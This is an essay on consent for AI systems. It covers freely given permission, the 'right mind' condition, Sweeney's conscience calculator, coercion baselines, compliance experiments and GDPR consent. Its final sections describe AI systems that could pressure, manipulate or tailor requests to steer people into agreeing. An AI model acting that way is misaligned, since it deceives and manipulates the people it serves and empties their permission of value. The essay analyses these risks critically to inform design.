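# Specifying consent for AI decisions: freely given permission, the "right mind" condition, and implicit and explicit consent

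## What consent changes, and a definition written for AI

Consent is permission that makes it acceptable for someone to do what would otherwise wrong the person giving it. It comes up in medicine, sex, sport, property and the handling of personal information, and in trivial matters like swapping seats on a flight. The consent-giver holds the right and gives the permission, and the consent-receiver may then act. Philosophers and courts ask whether the consent-giver was free to refuse, knew enough about the act and was in a fit state to decide. Permission that meets these conditions is valid consent, which means the act no longer wrongs the consent-giver.

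A consent-receiver can be an AI system. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed acts on the patient's body, and a software agent that pays bills or reads mail acts on someone's property and private information. Such systems need a definition of permission that they can apply to particular cases. In 2024 Sean Sweeney, an independent author, wrote one as part of a "conscience calculator" for advanced AI. His definition relies on ideas that philosophers still dispute, so those ideas come first.

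### How a permission removes a duty

Suppose a man late for a flight asks to borrow a friend's car. Until she agrees, he owes her a duty not to take it, which corresponds to her right over the car. By agreeing, she temporarily waives that right and releases him from the duty. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, starts from this case and adds that taking the car might still be wrong if the trip hardly matters and her family badly needs the car that week. Her family could still complain, because she gave up only her own complaint.

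Consent can release someone from a duty to the person who gives it, but the act may still wrong someone else. A patient who agrees to an operation releases the surgeon from a duty not to cut her, but the surgeon may still do wrong by giving her a slot that a sicker patient needed. Similarly, an invited dinner guest is not trespassing, but if he came instead of visiting his sick brother as promised, he wrongs his brother, though not the host.

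An act can also be permissible without consent. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, notes that a person may take someone's mug without asking if a life depends on it and the owner suffers only mild inconvenience. Whether the owner consented and whether the act is permissible are therefore separate questions, and an AI system that answers one has not answered the other. Bolinger adds that consent also changes bystanders' reasons to act. If a man takes a mug without permission, other people have some reason to help the owner get it back, and her consent removes that reason.

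Some theorists think consent does less than this. *The Normative Force of Consent* (Hurd, 2024) sorts the possible accounts into eight types. On six of them, consent removes obligations that the receiver would otherwise have. On the other two, it only bars the giver from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. On those two accounts, a form signed for a machine would protect its operator from the signer's complaints without making the act any better. Sweeney's definitions fit the first group, since on his wording a permitted act does not violate rights.

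As Renzo points out, people can waive by consenting only the duties that others owe to them, so nobody can consent to someone taking a neighbour's car. They also cannot give or revoke consent for a past act, because the person who acted could not have respected a decision that had not yet been made.

Healey (2022) argues in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that permission matters even when a person has full control over what happens to them. He imagines a wife, Mary, who can raise a protective barrier whenever her husband tries to have sex with her against her will. She has full control, but something is badly wrong with the marriage if she has to use the barrier, because her husband does not treat her refusal as a reason to stop. Healey makes this claim chiefly about close relationships, and how much of it carries over to machines is unclear. But the distinction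 between control and permission does carry over. An off switch limits what a machine can do to a person, but that person's permission may still play no role in the machine's decisions.

### Wanting, giving in and promising

People often permit what they don't want. Bolinger's example is a host who lets someone he dislikes come to his party. People can also want something without permitting it. Renzo imagines a device that reads desires without error and reveals that a woman would like a certain man to kiss her. He may move close to her, but he still has to wait, because she might decide not to allow what she desires. Likewise, a system that predicts what someone would like, however accurately, hasn't obtained their consent, because consent is something the person does.

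Giving in is different again. In Texas in 1992, a stranger with a knife broke into a woman's apartment to rape her, and she agreed to submit if he wore a condom. A grand jury refused to indict him, and a participant later said that several members had taken the apparent bargain for consent. The legal theorist Peter Westen thinks they confused two kinds of consent. The woman gave "factual consent", a choice to go along under the circumstances, but not "legal consent", which also requires knowledge, rational capacity and enough freedom. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of Westen's book, argues that her choice shouldn't be called consent at all, because it gave her attacker no right to anything. Westen and Hurd agree that he raped her. For a specification, though, Hurd's usage looks safer, because a field labelled "consent" that is true for a person at knifepoint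 could lead to the same mistake the grand jury made.

Promising is the act most similar to consent. In both, a person changes rights and duties by deciding to, which is why Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, calls them seemingly magical powers. A promise puts the speaker under a new obligation, while consent gives someone else a new freedom. The philosopher Tom Dougherty infers from the similarity that the two work by the same mechanism: a promise binds only once the promisor has communicated it, so consent should need communication too. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree with him about promises but reply that consent does not need to be communicated.

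### In the mind, in the open, or both

That exchange is part of a dispute with three main positions. On the mental-state view, a person consents when she decides to drop her objection, whether or not anyone finds out. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that outward signs are evidence of consent but not part of it, though they affect how much someone is to blame for acting with or without them. On the communicative view, consent is an outward act. Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, takes this view and stresses that many kinds of behaviour can count as consent, not only speech. Hybrid views require both the inner decision and the outward act.

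Intuitions support both the communicative view and the mental-state view. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a reference blog for law students, favours the communicative view because it sounds odd to say "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone". It adds that most jurisdictions nonetheless define legal consent as a mental state. Renzo offers a case that supports the mental-state view. A father watches through a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father cannot reach him and does not want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks the son has not stolen it, though he has still treated his father with disrespect.

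An American case, *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), shows the problem an observer faces. As Hurd tells it in her review of Westen, a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, not realising that an injection was coming, and the doctor vaccinated her. A vaccinating robot with a camera, in the doctor's place, might see both this woman and a second who has decided to have the injection but stands with her arms at her sides.

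| View of consent | Arm out, no inner decision | Inner decision, no outward sign | What the camera can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | No consent | Consent | Only evidence, for or against |
| Communicative, where a public signal is enough | Consent, if holding out an arm has that meaning there | No consent | Whether there is consent |
| Hybrid | No consent | No consent | That consent is absent, never that it is present |

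Hurd, who treats consent as a mental state, says that the doctor violated the first woman's rights but has an excuse, since he had no reasonable basis for suspecting a mistake. Bolinger finds it unsatisfying to separate the violation from the excuse in this way, and her argument bears directly on machines. Suppose Arnold asks Beth, a surgeon, for an operation that he would like but does not strictly need. If Beth's permission depends on Arnold's mental state, his signature and words are only evidence of it. She may do everything right and still discover that she has wronged him and owes him compensation. A conscientious surgeon might well decline for that reason. Arnold then can't get the operation he wants, and consent has failed to serve one of the purposes that make it valuable. Bolinger argues that many communicative theories have the same problem, because they require the giver to *intend*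 to communicate, and nobody can observe that either.

Her remedy is to count certain public signals as consent, even when the person giving them did not mean to consent. Two conditions keep this from binding people unfairly. Most people in the community must know what the signal means and expect others to know it, and everyone must be able to avoid giving it without undue burden. If a woman tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow the car and that the key is on the hook, her words meet both conditions, so she cannot complain afterwards that she wasn't really thinking.

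However, a receiver's reasonable belief that someone has consented is not enough. In another of Bolinger's cases, a nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and says he saw the patient sign it, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never signed. The doctor is blameless, but if she operates she wrongs the patient and owes compensation, because the patient gave no signal. An AI system that reads a consent entry in a hospital database is in the same position, because it has seen a record of a signal, and someone else's error may have produced that record.

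The dispute is hard to settle. Bolinger and Renzo both distrust arguments from intuitions about cases. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, doubts that there is a single right answer, because she thinks more than one candidate can turn prohibitions into permissions. Even mental-state theorists blame a person who goes ahead without good reason to believe the other person consents, so on every view the receiver must look for signs of consent. For design purposes, the views differ mainly over who bears the loss when a sign is misleading.

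Renzo, who defends a version of the mental-state view, argues that in the full-blooded case the receiver must respond to signs of the decision this person actually made. It is not enough to infer the decision from what such a person would normally decide, even if inference proved more accurate in the long run. A refusal made on a whim still counts as a refusal. If Renzo is right, a good statistical model of a user cannot substitute for the user's permission.

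### The conscience calculator

Sweeney's proposal turns these ideas into rules for a machine. It is an independent author's forum proposal, and no experiment supports it. Sweeney says he does the work unpaid and takes the lack of upvotes as a sign of little interest. On his profile, under the name sweenesm, he gives his training as ceramic engineering research. He posted the calculator to two discussion forums on 12 August 2024 and added the definitions a month later. A tally of links on the page of his earlier *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to* shows it at 1 point on one forum and −2 on the other. The proposal is worth examining because it commits to a specific wording that is short enough to discuss clause by clause.

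The calculator is a guard-rail for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can pursue goals across many fields. The AGI generates plans to reach a goal, such as making its user a lot of money. A separate, weaker AI checks each plan against a list of "conscience breaches", estimates how heavily the breaches weigh, and approves or rejects the plan. It would reject a plan that involves stealing, for example. If every plan involves a breach, the system chooses the one with the lowest total weight. A reader of the *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator* complained that its code was a set of "hard-coded suggestively-named variables" with nothing to connect them to reality. The complaint also applies to consent, because a definition of permission helps a machine only if something can detect, from a face or a message, whether the definition is met.

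Sweeney defines freely given permission as permission given "while not under threat of force" and "while not having relevant information intentionally withheld". Being in one's "right mind" means "having a healthy mental state, sane and rational", as opposed to extreme distress or a chemically altered state in which one "isn't thinking very straight". His examples of people who might not qualify include someone very upset about a breakup, people who are sleep-deprived or drunk, and people with a concussion, dementia, schizophrenia, depression or PTSD.

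He does not define implicit and explicit permission in a separate entry. He explains implicit permission through examples in the definition of a violation of body integrity. A system may assume that an unconscious person wants to stay alive unless there is a written agreement to the contrary. It may also infer permission, or the lack of it, from norms, such as the norm against making too much noise late at night.

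These conditions then enter four further definitions, and not in the same combination.

| Wrong | Freely given? | Right mind? | Implicit permission accepted? | Exception for proportional self-defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating the right to life (intentional or negligent killing) | Required | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Violating the right to body integrity (doing something physical to a body, or threatening to) | Required | Required | Yes | Yes |
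| Violating the right to property (doing something to it, or limiting its use by threats) | Required | Required | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Stealing (taking or using property, including destroying it and trespassing) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |

The definitions in the last two rows are inconsistent. Stealing is using property without "implicit or explicit permission", whether or not the person giving permission is in their right mind. A property violation is acting on property without permission freely given by someone in their right mind, and it is unclear whether implicit permission counts. If a drunk man tells a robot to take his bicycle, he has given explicit permission, so the robot does not steal it, but it does violate his right to property. A visitor who takes a biscuit from a plate on the table without asking has implicit permission, so he isn't stealing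 either, but it is unclear whether he violates the host's property right. Yet the list of breaches treats the two as one item, "stealing (violating a human's property rights)". Sweeney calls the list a first draft and includes "stealing" and "rights violations" among the terms that still need precise definitions. Property here also includes information, so the inconsistency affects private data too.

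### What turns on consent

He sorts the breaches into two main levels, which he calls lexical. Lying, stealing and minor pain are on level 0, and torture and murder are on level 1. A third level holds breaches too slight to count. Within a level, enough small breaches can outweigh a large one. But no number of level 0 breaches can outweigh one on level 1, so lying every day for a lifetime never weighs as much as one murder.

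Consent can move a killing from level 1 to level 0. Level 1 includes "intentionally killing a human (violating their right to life)", while level 0 includes killing someone "as requested in an assisted suicide". The requested killing still counts as a breach because, as with the borrowed car, permission removes the wrong to the person who gives it but may leave other objections standing. Under one purchase agreement that he considers, refusing a user's order is also a level 0 breach, because the user owns the AI. The system would therefore weigh an order against other level 0 breaches, but would never commit a level 1 breach to obey one. An owner's order could thus outweigh the objection to killing a dying person only if her request to die was valid.

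Given that much weight on a single finding, one would expect consent to appear in the arithmetic. It doesn't. In a follow-up from late 2024 he revised his method for weighing rights violations, built on this equation for the right to life:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

Here *h* is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and *c* is how much they are to blame for being there. A weight of 1 is roughly that of letting one typical person die. For someone in little danger, with *h* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.5, the weight is about 91,000. For someone in full danger through no fault of their own, it drops to 100. The versions for body and property multiply a similar fraction by the size of the damage, with property rights counting a hundredth as much.

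No term represents permission. The follow-up adds levels of blameworthiness for attackers and careless people, and a way to handle uncertainty about which level applies. If the system assigns equal probability to bad intent in the moment (maximum weight 0.01) and gross negligence (maximum about 3), it averages the two maximums to get 1.505. He gives no matching step for a permission that is only probably valid. Consent enters earlier, as a yes-or-no condition in the definitions that determines whether there is a violation to weigh.

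The equation comes closest to reflecting the giver's own will in its treatment of suicide. For a person attempting suicide, *h* and *c* are both 1, so the weight is zero, lower than for a murderer. That zero comes from culpability, and the calculation doesn't include whether the person gave anyone permission or whether someone in that much distress was in their right mind.

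## Freely given permission: threats, pressure and unequal power

Sweeney's definition of freely given permission excludes only one kind of pressure, a threat of force. It rules out permission given to a robber who holds a gun, but not to an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you". Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that many theorists call this proposal coercive. The definition also doesn't rule out permission given to a blackmailer who threatens to expose a secret, a carer who threatens to walk out on a man who can't get out of bed alone, or a landlord who says he will keep a deposit he owes. None of them threatens force, so if they hide nothing, the permission they get counts as freely given.

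The wording also excludes too much. The person must give permission "while not under threat of force", and "while" concerns only timing. Suppose a woman whose former partner has threatened to beat her asks a locksmith to drill out her old lock. Because she is under threat of force when she gives permission, the locksmith violates her right to property under the definition as written. Similarly, a prisoner is under constant threat of force from his guards, so under this definition he could never validly agree to a filling from the prison dentist. A usable definition has to say that a threat invalidates permission only when the two are connected.

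If a nursing robot pins a patient's arm down and injects him, he has not given permission. Kiener calls this physical coercion and contrasts it with volitional coercion, in which the victim acts, but under a threat. Only volitional coercion produces something that looks like consent.

### Telling a threat from an offer

Modern work on threats starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, one person coerces another when he wants to keep her from doing something, credibly tells her that he will make her regret doing it, and succeeds partly because she wants to avoid what he threatens. In cases of consent, he wants to keep her from refusing, so the threat must be tied to her refusal. The former partner never threatened the woman with anything for turning the locksmith away, so his threat does not invalidate the permission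 she gave.

Offers have the same form as threats. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell them apart, one takes whichever the person likes less, the result of agreeing or of refusing, and compares it with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. If she refuses the robber, he hurts her, whereas she would normally walk home unharmed with her wallet. She is worse off than the baseline, so he has made a threat. If she refuses someone selling holidays, she gets no holiday, but she wouldn't normally get a free one, so he has made an offer. Some proposals combine a reward for agreeing with a penalty for refusing ("sign and I'll pay you, refuse and I'll hurt you"). These count as threats, because the penalty is the result that is compared with the baseline.

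The method takes little judgment except in choosing the baseline. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can be read in more than one way, as his own example shows. An owner who beats his slave every morning says one day that he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since refusing leaves the slave no worse off, but it is plainly a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat him.

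The baseline can also be the situation just before the proposal. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, accounts that focus on the victim typically use this baseline. The three baselines differ in the following invented case. A company rents a lifting robot to a disabled man under a contract that entitles him to two sessions a day. For months the company has provided only one, to save money. This week it is running a trial with three, and everyone expects it to go back to one on Monday. On Friday the company asks his permission to film him in his bedroom and tells him how many sessions he will get from Monday if he refuses. The table gives two versions of that announcement.

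| Baseline | Sessions a day | If refusal leaves him one session | If refusal leaves him two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected (what was going to happen) | 1 | Offer | Offer |
| Pre-proposal (what he has on Friday) | 3 | Threat | Threat |
| Moral (what the company owes him) | 2 | Threat | Offer |

Only the moral baseline gives a sensible answer in both versions. If he loses a session the company owes him by refusing, the company is using its own breach of contract to get the film. If refusing only returns him to two sessions, he loses an extra that he had no claim to keep. Under the expected baseline, the company benefits from neglecting him, since the worse it usually treats him, the more of its proposals count as offers. Under the pre-proposal baseline, ending any free trial counts as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, includes a similar objection from the philosopher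 Harry Frankfurt, that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer.

Where the expected and moral baselines differ, Nozick instead used whichever the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers not to be beaten. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should matter only when the two differ. But if it always matters, almost any commercial condition becomes coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of customers who would prefer free electricity. On Gorr's view, a company that threatens to cut off those who don't pay would be coercing them.

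Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) has become the standard defence of the moral baseline. His test for coercion requires that the proposer threaten to make the person worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and that she have no reasonable choice except to give in. A person threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but she could still reasonably refuse to commit murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thinks several baselines are useful, depending on what a particular claim of coercion is meant to settle.

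The second part of Kiener's test allows some consent to remain valid despite a wrongful threat. His example is a threat to break someone's windows unless they consent to something. The threat is wrong, but the victim may have other ways to escape it, or may be able to claim compensation later, so it may be too weak to invalidate their consent. A machine that asks for consent has little need for this allowance, because it can withdraw its own threat and ask again. That is easier than working out whether the threat was serious enough to invalidate the consent.

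A moral baseline has drawbacks. Someone has to list what each party owes the other, and a contract that settles the number of lifting sessions may not settle how much patience a carer owes a difficult patient. Critics also say the approach is circular, since it uses wrongfulness to identify coercion and then uses coercion to explain what was wrong. And a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, although he may be acting properly. Kiener reports, however, that people who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when it invalidates consent. They need a further judgement about whether the threat was legitimate or how bad the alternatives were. A specification of consent has to say when coercion invalidates consent, so its author still has to make moral judgements when using one of these definitions.

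Joel Feinberg instead judged coercion by how much pressure the person feels. His account needs no baseline, but it implies that a very tempting offer could coerce someone, and so could a threat to pat someone on the back if that person had a dire fear of it. The second result looks less odd when whoever makes the threat knows about the fear, as an AI system with years of the person's messages might well. Still, felt pressure works better as a reason to examine a case more closely than as the test for coercion, because under that test an unusually good salary would make a job contract void.

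### Blackmail and warnings

The moral baseline does not rule out blackmail. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report a man's crimes to the police unless he enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate and nobody owes him silence, so refusing would leave him no worse off than he ought to be. Some theorists therefore also require the threatened consequence to be a fitting response to refusal. An employer may say "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you", because dismissal is a fitting response to work left undone. Reporting a man to the police is not a fitting response to his refusing to join a clinical trial, because his crimes have nothing to do with the trial.

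Under the added rule, an AI system that attaches a consequence to a refusal must check whether it may bring about that consequence at all, and whether it may do so *because the person refused*. For example, a bank's software agent may close an overdrawn account, but it may not threaten to close it unless the customer hands over her contact list, even if it would have been entitled to close the account anyway.

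A threat differs from a warning in that the speaker controls the consequence. If a surgeon tells a patient that he will lose his leg without an operation, she gives him a frightening reason to agree, but she would not cause the loss. If she says she will stop his painkillers unless he agrees, she is threatening him. Feinberg describes a coercer as someone who has changed the victim's options so that the victim can no longer both refuse and escape the harm. When the surgeon warns her patient about his leg, he can't do both either, but the cause is his disease and not something she did.

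Software can make a threat read like a warning. For example, the message "If you do not accept the new terms, your heating will stop working" is a warning if an old component really will fail without the update. If the manufacturer wrote the software to shut down on refusal, the message is a conditional proposal, and whether it is a threat depends on what the customer is entitled to. A false warning is wrong because it is a lie, even though the person giving it threatens nothing.

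### Threats from someone else

A threat can also come from someone other than whoever wants the permission. Suppose a hospital's AI system asks a man whether he agrees to donate a kidney to his sister. He says yes because his father has threatened to throw him out of the house if he refuses. The hospital does not know about the threat.

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, treats the father's threat much as he would treat one from the hospital. He holds that an illegitimate threat makes consent invalid if it controls the decision, whoever makes the threat, while legitimate threats and very weak ones do not. His reason, as *Consenting under Third-Party Coercion* (2022) reports it, is that the coerced person is not making the decision herself. But Millum adds that the invalidity of the consent does not settle what the receiver should do. If the surgeon refuses to operate, the son keeps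 his kidney but may lose his home.

A case in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) challenges any simple rule that such threats invalidate consent. Badguy threatens Goodguy, who hires a bodyguard only because of the threat. Yet the contract seems valid, and the bodyguard may keep his fee. Enoch explains this by arguing that people consent to one thing *rather than another*. If Goodguy paid Badguy, he would be paying rather than suffering violence, and Badguy already owed him freedom from violence. He pays the bodyguard rather than go unprotected, and the bodyguard never owed him free protection. The validity of consent therefore depends on what the two parties already owed each other, so Enoch in effect uses a separate moral baseline for each pair of people.

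Other replies to Millum also focus on the receiver. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that the consent is valid if the person's options include all those the receiver has a duty to offer and none that the receiver has a duty to withhold because they would reduce her autonomy. *Consenting under Third-Party Coercion* also makes validity depend on the receiver's behaviour, arguing that coercion invalidates consent that someone obtained by coercion, but not consent that coercion merely motivated. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting under Coercion*, argue instead that consent given under third-party coercion is only ever partly valid.

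The receiver-focused accounts suit a machine better in one respect, since it can check its own conduct more easily than what happened at the family's home. They suit the kidney case less well, because the son is about to lose an organ under threat, and it seems too quick to call his permission valid just because the hospital's forms were in order. But Gerver's condition can be demanding. If a hospital has a duty to offer donors a private conversation and a discreet way to back out, a system that skips them has not offered every option it owed. A private conversation also serves the interest that Renzo thinks receivers have in knowing which duties they still owe. The son may not mention the threat even in private, but he is very unlikely to mention it in front of his father.

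### Desperate circumstances and exploitative offers

A patient with a tumour may agree to surgery only because he will die without it. Most people think his consent is valid, and Millum notes the common view that pressure from natural misfortune does not invalidate consent. If it did, the sickest people could never authorise their own treatment. Judged against the moral baseline, the surgeon's proposal is an offer of help, because the surgeon did not cause the tumour.

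It is harder to tell whether permission is freely given when someone profits from the other person's misfortune. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) considers a worker who must either take a badly paid job or starve. Nozick denied that this was coercion, because the employer acts within his rights. Zimmerman disagrees and thinks offers can coerce too. In his island example, a destitute person accepts a pittance from the only employer, who has also been stopping anyone from building boats. The job leaves the worker better off than destitution but worse off than he would be if the employer allowed boats, so Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement may be mostly verbal. The employer already coerces the worker by keeping him on the island, so the wage offer itself need not be what coerces him.

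If nobody had interfered with the boats, Zimmerman would call this exploitation rather than coercion, because the stronger party uses its bargaining position to keep most of the gains from a deal that still leaves the weaker party better off. Joan McGregor doesn't think coercion depends on who caused the weakness. For her, it is enough that the weaker party depends on the stronger one, and that the stronger one can influence whether she suffers some serious harm and takes advantage of this. The only company able to repair the software in someone's wheelchair comes close to meeting these conditions, even if it did nothing to prevent alternatives.

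Feinberg's example of the lecherous millionaire is the hardest case for the distinction. The millionaire offers to pay for treatment that will save a poor woman's child, provided that she has sex with him. He did not cause the illness, and we can assume he doesn't owe her the money. Feinberg calls this coercion because the millionaire has arranged her options so that she must comply or suffer something unacceptable. If Feinberg is right and the coercion invalidates her consent, the sex wrongs her in the same way as other sex without consent. On the moral baseline, her consent is valid, and the millionaire wrongs her by exploiting her need. I don't think baselines can settle which description is better, and few people would want a machine to rely on the second one.

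Medical ethics has more ordinary versions of this problem. Kiener lists paying people to join clinical trials or sell a kidney when they have no other way to earn what they need, and offering sex offenders early release if they agree to chemical castration. Banning such offers can take away a poor person's best option, so a specification should record exploitation separately from invalid consent. With a single yes-or-no field, the designer would have to either void every hard bargain or treat the terms as acceptable because someone signed them.

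### A polite request

People also agree to things when nobody has threatened them or exploited their need. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) examines the effect of simply being asked, in the context of police searches. American police may search a person without a warrant if she agrees voluntarily, and judges usually find consent voluntary when officers kept their weapons put away and spoke in a conversational tone. Sommers and Bohns suspected that judges underestimate how hard it is to say no.

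The researchers brought students into a laboratory one at a time. The experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes. An experimenter asked about half of the students, "can you please unlock your phone and hand it to me?" The experimenter explained only that he or she needed to take it out of the room for a moment "to check for some things". If a student complied, the experimenter took the phone outside, waited five seconds and brought it back. The other students read about the request and predicted what they would do and what a reasonable person would do.

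A second study repeated this with new participants and told half of them, in an added sentence, that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment.

| Condition | Handed over the phone | Predicted that they would | Said a reasonable person would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 97.1% | 27.6% | 14.1% |
| Study 2, no notice | 90.4% | 12.2% | 26.5% |
| Study 2, told they could refuse | 83.0% | 30.4% | 39.1% |

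In the first study, 100 of the 103 students handed over their phones, 56 without hesitating. Fewer than ten asked what the search was for. The students rated how free they felt to refuse at an average of 3.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who only imagined the request expected to feel freer, averaging 4.14.

The notice changed people's beliefs more than their behavior. Among participants who received it, 81% understood that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of the others, but those who faced the actual request did not report feeling significantly freer. Sommers and Bohns conclude that informing people of their rights does little because people comply for social reasons. Their evidence that the information does little is weaker than their evidence for high compliance. Five of 52 students refused without the notice and nine of 53 refused with it, which is too small a sample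 to determine the notice's effect. By a rough calculation from those counts, it could have cut compliance by as much as 20 percentage points or slightly raised it.

The gap also appears outside laboratories. Los Angeles police asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search over six months in 2006, and all but three agreed. Online participants, who could earn a dollar for guessing the number closely, guessed 65% on average. Agreement is lower elsewhere but still high. EFF, an American digital rights group, puts it at about 85% for white drivers and 88% for minority drivers in Illinois between 2015 and 2018. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) then varied the type of search, its consequences and the people recruited. People who imagined a request again expected to feel freer than those who received one felt.

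None of this proves that the students' consent was invalid. Nobody threatened them, and handing a phone to a university researcher for a moment may be a reasonable act of trust. Most of the students who faced the request in the second study thought a reasonable person would comply. But the experiments do show that a "yes" is poor evidence that someone felt free to say "no". They also cast doubt on a designer's judgement that any user could easily decline her consent prompt, because she is in the same position as the students who predicted they would keep their phones.

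Sommers and Bohns offer three explanations for why people comply. People may defer to authority, though a student in ordinary clothes has little authority. They may comply out of habit, as in an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people let someone jump a photocopier queue "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information. Or they may want to avoid the awkwardness of implying that the other person can't be trusted. In earlier work by Bohns and colleagues, fewer people complied when a request came by email or flyer than when someone asked in person, which supports the third explanation. Sommers and Bohns therefore expect more refusals if people can tick "no" in private, and little benefit from a form if the person asking stays beside them while they fill it in.

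### The test in data protection law

Data protection law has a detailed test of free consent that does not depend on threats. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is in force across the European Union and, in a British version, in the UK, requires consent to the use of personal data to be "freely given". *What is valid consent?*, guidance from the British regulator (ICO), explains what an organisation has to check.

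In law, consent is suspect where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially when the organisation is a public authority or an employer. An employee who agrees to wear a location tracker after her manager politely asks has not been threatened, but her agreement may still not count as freely given. The phone experiments suggest that this caution is wise.

The organisation must also keep consent separate from other terms. The ICO describes an online furniture store that won't complete a sale unless the customer lets it share her details with other homeware shops. The sale doesn't require sharing them, so her consent is not freely given. The store may insist on passing her address to the courier, because it cannot deliver the furniture otherwise. If it wants data for several purposes, it should let her consent to each one separately where possible.

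Finally, she must be able to refuse, or to withdraw later, without detriment, which means without being penalised. Missing out on a reward does not count. If a shop's loyalty scheme gives vouchers to members who accept marketing, the ICO does not regard it as a detriment that people who don't accept get none. The shop must still be careful not to penalise them unfairly.

The voucher rule fits the moral baseline, since nobody has a prior claim to a voucher, but the furniture rule doesn't. The store owes nobody a sofa, so a customer who refuses and goes without one is no worse off than she ought to be. Wertheimer would call the store's proposal an offer, but the law presumes that the resulting consent is invalid. The furniture rule is closer to the one about blackmail, in that the store may decline to sell, but not because she refused something unrelated to the sale. Legislators chose a stricter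 standard than most philosophers apply to threats. For software, this standard has a practical advantage, because it is often easier to establish whether a service needs a piece of data than how much pressure someone felt.

The French regulator, CNIL, applies the same standard to AI training data. Its *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) says that valid consent often seems impossible when a developer collects data from the open web, because the developer has no contact with the people concerned and may be unable to identify them. It tells developers to find another legal basis in such cases. Their use of the data may still be lawful, but they shouldn't describe it as something people agreed to.

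### When the AI does the asking

An AI system that asks for permission can itself put pressure on people to agree. Sommers and Bohns did not test machines, and their explanations suggest different effects. If people comply out of embarrassment, they may find it easier to refuse a message on a screen than a student in the same room. If they comply out of habit, a screen could make them less likely to refuse, since they already click through so many prompts. A robot that waits beside a hospital bed with its arm extended might trigger both embarrassment and habit.

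An AI system can also pressure a person without asking for anything. Kiener describes researchers in El Paso who put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of their weight while they bought food. One philosopher argues that the shame this causes could make the mirrors coercive. Software can go further than the mirrors did, because it can tailor the pressure to each user. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The harm condition makes this ban narrower than a theory of consent would need. A system could manipulate someone into permitting a harmless use of her photographs and stay within the law, though her permission would be worth little.

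*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives designers a more precise vocabulary for such failures. London and Heidari model a person's freedom as the set of lives she could actually lead, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. They use this model to separate coercion from deception, exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism. A threat could then be described as removing the life in which she refuses and is left in peace, while an ordinary offer adds a possible life without removing any. London and Heidari do not intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and they expect serious technical and ethical problems for anyone who tries.

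Ramana Kumar raises a problem that would remain even if a system never threatened or lied. In *Consent across power differentials*, a short forum post, he asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person they have a great deal of control over. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. The babysitter can offer a free choice between the park and the garden, but she also decides what the child sees before choosing, and she knows what the answer will be. She can bring about any sign of consent she might look for, perhaps without meaning to.

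Kumar finds that the difficulty remains even when the powerful party sincerely wants to respect the other's autonomy. He counts intelligence, speed and knowledge as forms of power, along with physical force and the support of others. Data protection law mainly addresses the power of institutions such as employers and public authorities. A system that could predict how a user would answer each version of a question would have a kind of power over her that no employer has had. By choosing the version, it would also choose her answer. This would be true even if it chose a neutral version, because it could predict her answer to that one too.

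He doubts that informing people and getting their agreement once could be enough, and stresses that they need room to object, change their minds and notice things they couldn't have anticipated. He considers whether the only real solution is to reduce the difference in power, which he does not think anyone can do completely. He also considers whether preferences are too unstable to be what we should respect. If they are, his best guess is some kind of continuing dialogue within an inclusive community. He says he has no complete answer.

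Designers can probably reduce part of the problem. They can fix the wording of a request in advance so that the system can't tailor it, or have someone else ask the question and record the answer. They could also give the user a waiting period during which the system may not raise the subject again. These measures limit the system's influence over the answer, but they work less well for a system that lives with someone, because it still shapes most of what happens to that person between requests.

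## Permission given without the relevant information

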